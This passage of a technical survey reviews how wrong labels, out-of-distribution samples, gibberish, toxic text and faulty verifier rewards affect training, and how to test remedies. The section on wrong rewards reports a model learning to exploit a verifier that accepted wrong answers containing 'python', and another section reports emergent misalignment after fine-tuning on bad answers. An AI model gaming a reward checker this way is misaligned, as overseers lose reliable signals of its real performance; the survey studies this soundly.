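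Weighting can reduce the influence of a wrong label, but it can't redirect that influence towards the right class. Zhang and colleagues compared several directions for the extra push while keeping its strength the same for every sample. Their chosen direction gave 1.2 points more than the best alternative, so the direction matters as well as the size. The gains are still modest next to those of DivideMix, a more elaborate method. With 80% noise on CIFAR-10, their method ends at about 75% accuracy, against 93% for DivideMix.

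All these calculations assume that labelling errors depend only on the true class. If annotators labelled every black cat "dog", a table of average error rates for cats wouldn't show that black cats were mislabelled more often than others. A network that had learned to call black cats dogs would assign these wrong labels a high probability.

### Learning weights from a few clean samples

A small set of hand-checked samples can replace both the list of bad samples and the assumption about the errors. In 2018, Ren and colleagues proposed a method that uses such a set, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes as online meta-learning. At each training step, the method checks whether learning from each sample in the batch would also lower the loss on the hand-checked set.

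The answer comes from comparing gradients. The gradient of a loss is the list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight in the network increased slightly. If gᵢ is the gradient for training sample i and g the gradient for the clean set, a small step that reduces the loss on sample i changes the clean loss in proportion to −g · gᵢ. The method therefore uses

weight of sample i = max(0, g · gᵢ)

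and then rescales the weights in the batch so that they add up to 1. A correctly labelled cat usually moves the network in much the same direction as the clean cats do, and gets a positive weight. A cat labelled "dog" moves it the opposite way and gets zero. An OOD sample gets a positive weight whenever it happens to be useful, so nobody has to decide whether a sketch counts as contamination.

Meta-Weight-Net (2019) learns a rule for weighting samples instead of a separate weight for each one. A second, much smaller network, trained using the clean set, takes a sample's loss and returns its weight. It can learn to give high-loss samples little weight if most of them are mislabelled, or more weight if most belong to rare classes. It can't easily do both, because a mislabelled sample and a correctly labelled one from a rare class may have the same loss.

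The clean set is essential. Xu and colleagues trained a weighting model and a classifier together on the same data, with no clean set. In their small experiments, the weights varied from sample to sample early on, then drifted towards a single constant value, which is the same as no weighting. With a clean set, the weights depend on data that the contaminated labels can't influence. Ren's method can also set weights to exactly zero, a case that the proofs about fading weights don't cover.

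The clean set also has to represent the target distribution. If it contains no black cats, it offers no direct evidence that black cats labelled "dog" are mislabelled. Both methods slow training, because each step requires extra gradient calculations. Someone with hand-checked samples could instead use them to tune a single α or to compare removal with training on everything. Either use is simpler when a reliable list of bad samples already exists.

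### A different label for known outliers

Reweighting cannot correct the label of an open-set sample, but someone who has identified such samples can keep the images and replace their labels.

In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) give every outlier a uniform label, which assigns equal probability to all classes. In a ten-class problem with no lorry class, the label for a picture of a lorry is 10% for each class. The loss on outliers has its own weight, and each batch is half target samples and half outliers.

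The idea is to remove misleading features. Suppose most cats in the training set were photographed indoors, so the network treats a carpet as evidence for "cat". Training on outliers with carpets but no cats teaches the network that carpets don't indicate the class. Features that occur only on cats, such as their faces, are unaffected because the outliers don't contain them. Lee and colleagues analyse this in a simple model in which the outliers share the misleading features of the target data but not the useful ones.

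Much of their evidence concerns adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures slightly altered to fool it. They added outliers from a large collection of small web images when training with two such methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures rose by 0.2 to 4.2 points in three of the four cases and fell by 0.9 points in the fourth. They also report gains for ordinary training. But experiments by Wei, Tao and colleagues showed that uniform labels do little to counter wrong labels elsewhere in the dataset.

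Another option is to give the outliers a class of their own. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, added a "dustbin" class to two networks. They trained one on handwritten digits from MNIST, with 10,000 pictures of printed letters in the dustbin, and the other on CIFAR-10, with 30,000 pictures of unrelated things from CIFAR-100 in the dustbin. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network without the outliers, which is equivalent to removing them.

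| Dataset | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with a dustbin class | New outliers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 88.58% | 95.36% |

The dustbin class barely reduced accuracy on digits but lowered it by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10. It also lets the network reject pictures it should not classify. Without it, the digit network assigned letters to digit classes with an average confidence of about 86%. The new outliers came from the same collections as those used in training, so other kinds may be harder to recognise.

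Whether this is worth losing two points depends on what the network will encounter. If it will only see cats and dogs, removing the lorries is simpler and, on this evidence, at least as accurate. If it will also see lorries, the known outliers are useful examples of what to reject. Neither new label suits a correctly labelled sketch of a cat or a cat labelled "dog". Relabelling the sketch would teach the network that cat-like shapes are no evidence for "cat", and the mislabelled cat needs its correct label.

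## Pretrained networks and language models

Most of the image networks described so far started from random weights and learned everything from the contaminated dataset. Many people instead start with a network pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own smaller dataset. The network then starts with useful features that the bad samples in the new dataset did not influence. But those features don't show which of the new samples are bad, and the pretraining data can be contaminated too.

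### Pretraining and out-of-distribution samples

De Silva and colleagues tested pretraining on their bird-versus-cat task, with ships and trucks as unmarked OOD samples. They trained WRN-10-2 for 100 epochs on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats, then fine-tuned it on 100 target pictures and a growing number of ships and trucks. They fine-tuned only the last layer for 50 epochs, then all the weights for another 50 at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. Pretraining lowered the error, but the error still rose with the number of OOD pictures.

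The test favoured pretraining, because the pretraining pictures showed the same two classes as the target task and outnumbered the target pictures 140 to 1. The network probably got worse because the fine-tuning loss covers only the new dataset. During fine-tuning, only the 100 target pictures counteract the ships and trucks labelled as animals. If suitable pretraining pictures are still available, some could be kept in the fine-tuning set, which would at least lower the OOD share.

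In experiments without pretraining, De Silva and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each number of OOD pictures. This didn't prevent the rise either, even though they compared the settings on clean target pictures.

### Fine-tuning image models on wrong labels

Wrong labels seem to do less harm to a pretrained model. *LiLAW* (2025), a paper on learned sample weights, reports that a pretrained vision model reached about 81% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100 with clean labels, and only four to five points less with 40% symmetric noise. In the results that Liu and colleagues cite for ordinary training from scratch, raising the noise from 20% to 40% alone lowered accuracy by more than ten points. The networks differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. LiLAW's learned weights changed the pretrained model's accuracy by less than one point at every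 noise rate up to 40%.

*LiLAW* recommends linear probing, which keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only the last layer, because full fine-tuning overfits wrong labels much more. With two classes and d features, a linear classifier can fit every possible labelling of at most d + 1 pictures. If the frozen network supplies 768 features, the last layer therefore cannot memorise random labels on 50,000 pictures and has to rely on patterns that many of them share.

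Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows more change than linear probing. It keeps each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

new matrix = W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, against 16.8 million for the full matrix. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) argues that this restriction limits memorisation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%.

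Limiting the adjustable weights doesn't help against errors that follow a simple pattern, such as black cats labelled "dog", if the frozen features record fur colour. The features also have to suit the images. According to *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026), pretraining on images from the same field works better than pretraining on ImageNet when many labels are wrong.

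That paper also tested pretrained models that map features in satellite images, using several kinds of label error that all left the same overlap with the correct labels. Shifting the labels out of place did the least harm on all nine datasets, although an earlier comparison had ranked it as the most harmful. So even for pretrained models, the share of wrong labels doesn't determine the harm.

A pretrained model can also help to find wrong labels. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, measures how well a picture matches a text. *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (2024) describes a detector that learns a positive and a negative text prompt for each class, then checks which of the two a picture matches better. CLIP was presumably trained on many pictures of black cats with captions that call them cats, which gives it outside knowledge that detectors lack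 if they rely only on a network trained on the contaminated dataset.

### Gibberish and abuse in pretraining text

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text supplies both the input and the label, so there are no annotators to make mistakes, but text from the web contains falsehoods, abuse and gibberish.

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added random tokens to 8 billion tokens of web text and trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on the mixture. When random tokens made up 5% of the training text, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2%, and at 20% it rose by about 1%. Part of this rise came from the fixed length of training, because adding random tokens left less room for real text.

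Gibberish, like a lorry labelled "cat", hardly contradicts the good samples. After a few random tokens, the model can distinguish gibberish from ordinary text, so its predictions for gibberish needn't affect those for ordinary sentences. Ru and colleagues similarly assume in their proof that clean text and noise never overlap.

They also warn that noise can lower accuracy on later tasks by 1.5%, but their results support this only for random tokens drawn mostly from one narrow part of the vocabulary list. With a linear classifier on the model's features, average accuracy on four text classification tasks was 71.2% without noise, 71.1% with 5% random tokens and 71.3% with 20%. It fell to 69.8% with tokens from the narrow range, and a slightly more flexible classifier closed that gap.

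Gibberish inside real documents can be more harmful. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens between the real ones and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, running each setting 20 times. Some runs diverged, meaning that the loss climbed well above its earlier minimum and stayed there, but no run on clean text did. Noise that used only five different tokens was the most harmful, whichever five they were. Real pages contain similar noise, in long codes that use only a few different characters.

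Deeper models were especially vulnerable. With only 5% noise, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights diverged in three of 20 runs. The models lacked a normalisation step that often stabilises training, so others may be more robust. Training steps that are too large can also cause divergence, but the attention scores, which measure how strongly a model links two tokens, differ between the two causes. The largest score passed about 1,800 early in training in unstable settings with noisy data, while the threshold with oversized steps was about 4,000.

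Toxic text is more like a correctly labelled out-of-distribution (OOD) sample, because it is fluent English but not the kind the model should write. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They also trained versions with added posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 5% to 25% of the total.

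They also tried to make the finished models less toxic, using steering and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Steering shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as the model generates text. DPO trains the model to favour better answers over worse ones. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

| Share of 4chan text | No treatment | Weak steering | Strong steering | DPO |
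|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

The toxic text made the untreated model worse but the treated models much better. For the model with 10% toxic text, strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. With more than 10% toxic text, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the steered model without 4chan text.

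This resembles the dip and rise in error as OOD samples increase, but the cause seems different. The untreated model became more toxic as the share of 4chan text increased, up to 20%, and the benefit appeared only after treatment. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough toxic examples to represent toxicity separately from other things, which makes the toxicity easier to suppress.

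Adding a moderate share of 4chan text also raised scores on MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects. This result is more comparable to the earlier dip. But the 4chan text was added to a fixed amount of clean text, so these models were also trained on more text overall.

### Wrong answers in fine-tuning data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports experiments on three tasks in which 20% to 40% of the training answers were wrong. When the task was to judge whether a review was positive, the wrong answer was the opposite of the correct one. For questions about a passage, it was a random answer to another question, and for translation into French, it was an unrelated sentence. The table gives accuracy for the review task and, for the other two, standard scores out of 100 that measure overlap with the correct answer. The Qwen2 model has half a billion weights and the Llama-2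 model has seven billion.

| Task and model | No wrong answers | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

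When there are only two possible answers and 40% of labels are wrong, the right answer is only slightly more common than the wrong one, and Qwen2 scores not far above guessing. Wrong translations have little in common with one another, so no single wrong answer is reinforced as strongly as the right one. This fits the small drops in performance on translation, but it doesn't explain the large drops on questions, where the wrong answers were also random. The Llama-2 results are also erratic. Its accuracy on reviews was higher with 30% wrong labels than with none, so single figures in this table deserve little weight.

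Simulated errors may again be too mild. The same paper cites earlier work that found BERT was robust to simulated wrong labels but much less robust to realistic ones that depended on the text.

Training on a narrow set of bad answers can also make a model behave harmfully elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on data with 10% incorrect answers made it much less accurate and less safe than the original model, and that subtle errors were especially harmful. The original model already did nearly perfectly on the tests, so fine-tuning had little to improve. The paper concludes that the safest course may be to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning.

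Known wrong answers can be used for training instead of being deleted. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the correct answers to 6,615 school science questions raised its accuracy from 60% to 66%, but the model still didn't separate correct answers sharply from the most plausible wrong ones. Training it on wrong answers as negative examples, which teach it what not to say, sharpened the distinction.

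### Wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each question, and a verifier checks them. The verifier is usually a program that compares each answer with a reference answer or runs a set of tests. In the simplest case, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. A common algorithm called GRPO then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to

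(reward − average reward of the group)/standard deviation of the group's rewards

where the group is all the answers to one question. If one of four answers is right, it gets a push of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. If such errors are random, right answers earn a higher average reward than wrong ones by

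J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed in theory and in programming experiments that the model learns when J is above zero and gets worse when J is below zero. Reversing each verdict with probability p gives J = 1 − 2p, so the model learns only when p is below 50%, the same limit as for wrong labels with two classes.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. When they reversed all the verdicts in 20% of the groups of answers, the average reward on new problems stayed within one point of the 89.0 reached with correct verdicts, though the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly three points. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual answers did more harm, lowering the best score by 3.6 points.

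A verifier that misjudges a single answer can mislead the model more than one that misjudges the whole group. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong. If the verifier reverses every verdict, all four get a reward of 1, and the model learns nothing because no answer scores above the others. If it reverses only one verdict, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and training reinforces it.

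Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, but a wrong reference answer stays wrong throughout training. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied such fixed errors in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked those wrong answers and excluded the 16.4% that were actually correct. Most of these had been marked wrong because the original reference was incomplete or the answer had an unusual format.

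When trained on the remaining wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on a standard test than when trained on correct ones. It did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. The model had produced the wrong answers itself, so training reinforced mistakes it already tended to make.

The table compares these results with others from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. The database task uses errors that people made in a real dataset, and Zhu and Kang corrected 62% of its 600 reference answers for comparison.

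| Task and model | Wrong rewards | Loss in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems, Qwen3 8B | All verdicts reversed in 30% of groups | 2.0 | Plesner and colleagues |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | Verdicts reversed for 40% of questions | 3.8 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All reference answers wrong | 9.0 | Zhu and Kang |
| Database queries, five models with 32 to 685 billion weights | 62% of reference answers wrong | 5.7 to 12.1 | Zhu and Kang |
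| Arithmetic | Verifier accepts wrong answers that contain "python" | 85.0 | Gupta and Joshi |

Despite their opposite titles, the two papers report similar results at error rates near 10%. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong reference answers, and Plesner and colleagues measured similarly small losses.

In the last row, the model learned to exploit the verifier's mistake, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A classifier can't change how many of its training labels are wrong, but a language model in this kind of training writes its own samples. If a certain word earns a reward, the model learns to use it more often, and the verifier makes more errors. When the same sort of trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

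Results also depend heavily on the model. According to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when up to 70% of the reference answers were wrong, while Llama's results got worse once 50% were wrong. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that such training helps them recall test answers memorised in pretraining.

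*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. In one comparison, the first version gained 0.6 points and the second gained 4.5. An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were right.

If the verifier's errors are random and their rates are known, there is a simple correction:

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate)/J

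On average, the corrected reward equals the reward a perfect verifier would give. But if GRPO's normalisation comes afterwards, it cancels the correction, because subtracting a constant from the rewards and dividing by a positive one leaves the normalised rewards unchanged. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two corrections for GRPO and reported that both helped. Zhu and Kang tested one with the true error rates and found no consistent benefit. The errors in their experiment were tied to particular questions, while the correction assumes that errors are random.

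Repairing the verifier is more direct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 38.5% of the answers a checker rejected were correct. The checker had often rejected them because of differences in language or notation. Repairing such false negatives raised the model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Tests can also accept wrong programs, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) proposes measuring these false positives on each task before training.

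### Rewriting, filtering and reweighting text

Removing or reordering words can change a text's meaning, so text has no exact counterpart to cropping and flipping images. People instead paraphrase sentences, translate them into another language and back (back-translation), or have a language model rewrite whole documents. Adding spelling mistakes also varies the input without changing the answer. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, misspelling about 10% of the words in 20% of the inputs changed scores by at most two points, and sometimes raised them.

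Suppose a review that reads "I couldn't put this book down" is wrongly labelled "negative". The paraphrase "I read it in one sitting" keeps the wrong label, just as a cropped photo of a cat labelled "dog" does. Paraphrasing can also make a correct label wrong, for example by turning "not bad" into "bad" in a review labelled "positive".

Pretraining text has no separate label, so a rewrite can correct an error in the text itself. A faithful paraphrase of "Sydney is the capital of Australia" repeats the mistake, and so does back-translation. A language model that has learned the correct fact might write "Canberra". But it might also replace a surprising truth with a common misconception, and it would tend to make the same change in every document. Scattered errors would then become consistent ones, which the next model is more likely to learn.

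Filtering removes documents that a classifier or a set of rules flags as bad. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at recognising it. Filtering for general quality also made the model worse at recognising toxic text, and more likely to write it. A filter can therefore remove useful examples, much as a detector of wrong labels can remove rare but correctly labelled images.

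Source reweighting changes how often the model reads each kind of text, such as books, code or web pages. It requires knowing where each document came from, but not which documents are bad. DoReMi, a method from 2023, first trains a small reference model on the original mixture. It then trains a second small model and repeatedly adjusts the sources:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(step size × excess loss)

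The excess loss is how much worse the second model predicts a source than the reference model does. The final, larger model trains on the resulting mixture. Neither small model can predict gibberish, so a source of gibberish has an excess loss close to zero, and its weight falls relative to sources with more left to learn. However, models can learn fluent falsehoods, so a source full of them could gain weight. DoReMi also gives every document in a source the same weight, whether it is good or bad.

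DoReMi needs no clean target samples, unlike the alpha-weighted objective, but it optimizes for good predictions on every source rather than on one target distribution. RegMix, a 2024 successor, trains many small models on different mixtures and uses regression to predict which mixture will do best on a chosen measure. If that measure is computed on clean target text, RegMix is closer to tuning alpha.

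None of these experiments compares rewriting, filtering and source reweighting on the same contaminated text. Li, Chen and colleagues come closest. They tested a method that marks each pretraining text as toxic or non-toxic and later asks the model for non-toxic text, which gave toxicity scores of 19.0 and 30.1 on their two tests. Training on filtered text and then steering weakly gave 36.3 and 24.8, while keeping 10% toxic text and steering weakly gave 16.3 and 20.1. For this one small model, keeping some toxic text gave lower toxicity scores on both tests than marking it or filtering it out, provided that the model was steered afterwards.

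## Checking that a remedy worked

A remedy that helps on one dataset can hurt performance on another, so anyone who uses one should test it on their own data. The test requires samples whose labels are known to be correct, even when the remedy doesn't.

### The procedure

1. Before any training, draw a random set of samples from the target distribution and check every label by hand. Keep these samples, and any near-copies of them, out of the training set. Use one part for validation, which means decisions such as when to stop training, and the other part only for the final test.
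2. Train one network in the ordinary way and another with the remedy, with the same augmentation and equally careful tuning. Repeat both with about five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the samples.
3. Train a third network on the presumed good samples alone, and a fourth after removing equally many samples at random.
4. Repeat the comparison at several levels of contamination, for instance by putting half of the suspects back or by adding more errors of the kinds that the hand check turned up.
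5. Record accuracy after every epoch, both overall and for each class.

A random sample can make a better validation set for step 1 than one picked by a detector. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) compared validation sets that hand-written rules had selected as "clean" with random samples that still contained wrong labels. The random samples worked better for correcting labels, because the selected ones gave a biased picture of clean data. If the dataset contains OOD samples, a random sample is also biased unless the people checking it discard everything outside the target distribution.

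The random removal in step 3 is a control, because removing any samples shrinks the dataset and often shortens training, which can affect accuracy. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports this comparison for a small vision transformer, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Share removed | Accuracy before removal | Without the flagged samples | Without as many random samples |
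|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote of three workers | 5.2% | 94.6% | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three workers | 29.8% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per picture | 20.6% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 0.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | 1.2% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 90.9% |

Random removal changes accuracy by less than one point, so nearly all of the gain in the first three rows comes from which samples were removed. The last two rows are a check for false alarms. When few labels are wrong, the detector flags few samples, and removing them barely reduces accuracy.

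Varying the amount of contamination helps to explain why a remedy improves results. If it works by countering bad samples, its advantage should grow as the number of bad samples rises. A constant advantage suggests a general improvement that would also appear on clean data. Randomly changed labels are a poor choice for this test because people's labelling errors usually do more harm.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to rare classes. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods, including Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss samples for each other. On skin lesion images with 20% instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled sample of two classes early in training, then misclassified all their test images. On an imbalanced set of tissue images, Co-teaching's best overall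 accuracy was 90.3%, against 88.2% for ordinary training, but it did worse on the rare classes.

The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also lists two measures for methods that select samples. Label precision is the share of selected samples whose labels are right, and label recall is the share of correctly labelled samples that the method selects. Hand-checking a few hundred selected and rejected samples gives an estimate of both. They can't replace test accuracy, because a method that scores better on them sometimes leads to a worse network.

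### How many clean samples the test needs

Suppose ordinary training gives an accuracy of 90% and the remedy gives 92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The number of test samples is then

n = 2.8² × v/0.02²

where v is the variance of the difference for a single sample. If each network has its own test set, v is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.164, and each set needs about 3,200 samples.

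Testing both networks on the same samples reduces the number needed, because samples that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose only the remedied network is right on 4% of the samples, and only the ordinary one on 2%. Then v is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, and about 1,200 samples are enough. If the shares are 6% and 4%, the number rises to about 2,000. With 500 samples, if the networks disagree on 6% of them, the smallest detectable difference is about three percentage points.

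A larger test set doesn't remove the variation between training runs with different random seeds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.6 points. The variation can be much larger. In some of Ma and colleagues' experiments with 50% noise, the reported spread over three seeds was more than five points.

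### When the validation labels are wrong too

Few people start with 1,200 verified samples. Pickler and colleagues note that the only validation set available typically has the same noise as the training set. Whether it is good enough to check a remedy depends on the errors in it.

With K classes and symmetric noise at rate η, a network with a true accuracy of a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − η) + (1 − a) × η/(K − 1)

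The first part counts samples on which the network and the label are both right, and the second counts those on which both give the same wrong class. Measured accuracy rises with true accuracy as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, the same condition that keeps the true label the most common. But noise shrinks the measured gap between two networks, to 78% of its true size at 20% noise with ten classes. Detecting the difference between 90% and 92% with separate test sets would then take about 12,800 samples with noisy labels per network, about four times the 3,200 needed with verified labels.

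Other kinds of contamination can reverse the ranking. The table gives three calculated examples.

| Validation set | True accuracy, network A | True accuracy, network B | Measured, A | Measured, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, 20% symmetric noise | 90% | 80% | 72.2% | 64.4% |
| Equal numbers of cats and dogs, 40% of cats labelled "dog" | 90% | 85% | 72% | 75% |
| 20% OOD samples | 90% | 80% | 82% | 83% |

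In the second row, network A recognises 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs, while B recognises 75% of the cats and 95% of the dogs. B's bias towards "dog" looks like skill because 40% of the cats are labelled "dog", so recognising a cat adds little to a network's score.

In the third row, the OOD samples might be ships labelled "bird" and trucks labelled "cat". Network A, trained without these samples, matches half of their labels by chance, while Network B, trained on them, matches 95%. A validation set that includes such samples is biased against remedies that stop a network from learning them.

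Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, defend noisy validation sets. They assume that errors depend only on the true class and that the true label is the most common one in each class. They then prove that a perfect classifier has the highest possible accuracy on the noisy distribution, which is 1 − η, and that

true error ≤ (1 − η − measured accuracy)/smallest lead

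where the smallest lead is the narrowest gap, in any class, between the share of the true label and that of a wrong one.

The example with cats and dogs meets both conditions. Its overall noise rate is 20% and its smallest lead is 60% − 40% = 20 points. A perfect classifier would measure 80%. Network B measures 75%, so its true error is at most 25%. Network A measures 72%, so its true error is at most 40%. Both bounds hold, since the true errors are 15% for B and 10% for A, but they don't show that A is better. The theorem covers nearly perfect networks and doesn't guarantee the correct order of two networks that both fall short.

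Chen and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 noisy validation samples, a network's accuracy on the noisy distribution is at most 4.8 percentage points below the measured value, with 99% probability. This holds for one network chosen in advance. For the best of 200 epochs, the same formula, adjusted for the 200 candidates, gives 7.0 points.

Their experiments support a narrower use of noisy validation data: choosing when to stop training. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the network from the final epoch reached 74.2% accuracy, while the network from the epoch that scored highest on 5,000 noisy validation images reached 90.1%. On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, using 14,000 noisy images to choose the epoch gave 69.1%, compared with 69.0% using 14,000 clean ones.

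Noisy labels probably work well for this check because memorising individual training errors doesn't help a network predict the errors in other samples, so its measured accuracy falls as it memorises. But a network can predict errors that follow a pattern it has learned. If annotators labelled black cats "dog" throughout the dataset, a network that learned to do the same would be scored as correct on those images. The theorem excludes such errors because they depend on the image.

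### Which epoch to report

Many papers on noisy labels report only the best test accuracy reached during training, which someone without clean test labels can't reproduce. This figure is also slightly too high on average because it is the maximum of many fluctuating measurements.

Best accuracy especially favours methods that memorise noisy labels late in training, because it records the peak and ignores the later drop. Ma and colleagues report three numbers side by side, including the test accuracy at the epoch that a noisy validation set would select. The table shows their results for nine-class tissue images with 50% symmetric noise.

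| Method | Best | Selected by noisy validation | Last (average of five epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for wrong labels | 94.6% | 94.3% | 58.8% |
| Co-teaching | 92.8% | 87.7% | 82.8% |

Co-teaching has the lowest best accuracy of the three methods but the highest last accuracy, by 24 points. It is the best choice for someone who trains to the end, but someone who can stop at the selected epoch would do better with either of the other two, even ordinary training.

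The selected accuracy is the closest to what a user would get, but noisy validation is less reliable when errors depend on the image. With 50% noise of that kind on images of blood cells, symmetric cross-entropy reached a best accuracy of 86.8% but only 76.2% at the selected epoch. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For DivideMix on the same images, the selected accuracy is 90.5% and the best is 85.0%, which is impossible if both come from the same runs.

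Tuning can also leak information about the test labels. Chen and colleagues point out that in many CIFAR-10 experiments, researchers chose the training settings using 10,000 clean samples, which someone with a contaminated dataset wouldn't have.

### What tuning cannot repair

A clean validation set doesn't guarantee a good result. De Silva and colleagues used an automatic search to tune the training settings on target pictures only, but the error on their bird-versus-cat task still rose as they added pictures of ships and trucks to the training data.

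They conclude that the problem is certain to occur in practice, where the validation set would be contaminated too. That is too strong a conclusion from one pair of tasks and one network, since a different search might have found better settings. But a plausible reason for the result is that ordinary training settings change how a network learns from the mixture, not the mixture itself. For instance, they would not undo the threshold's shift in the example of two classes on a line.

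The ordinary network in a comparison needs to be tuned as carefully as the one trained with the remedy. Otherwise, part of the remedy's apparent gain may come from better settings. If the ordinary network's target error still rises with contamination after this tuning, more tuning of the same settings is unlikely to help, and removal or reweighting is the better option.

### When the benchmark decides the winner

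A method's published results may not carry over to a dataset with different errors, even at the same noise rate. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) created wrong labels for CIFAR-10 by damaging the pictures, for instance with artificial frost or grain, and having four classifiers label the damaged versions. They compared these labels with those from an older benchmark, in which imperfect classifiers had labelled undamaged pictures. All the networks in the table trained on the undamaged pictures, and the accuracies are averages over three seeds.

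| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older benchmark, low noise | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Pictures with light frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Older benchmark, high noise | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Pictures with moderate grain | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

At low noise, the methods rank the same under both kinds of error. At high noise, Co-teaching beats ordinary training by 2.5 points on the older benchmark but loses by almost 16 points on the labels that classifiers gave to grainy pictures. The classifiers called so many of these pictures "frog" that only 24% of the pictures with that label were frogs. When errors concentrate on one class like this, a network can learn them as easily as correct labels, and a low loss no longer indicates a correct label.

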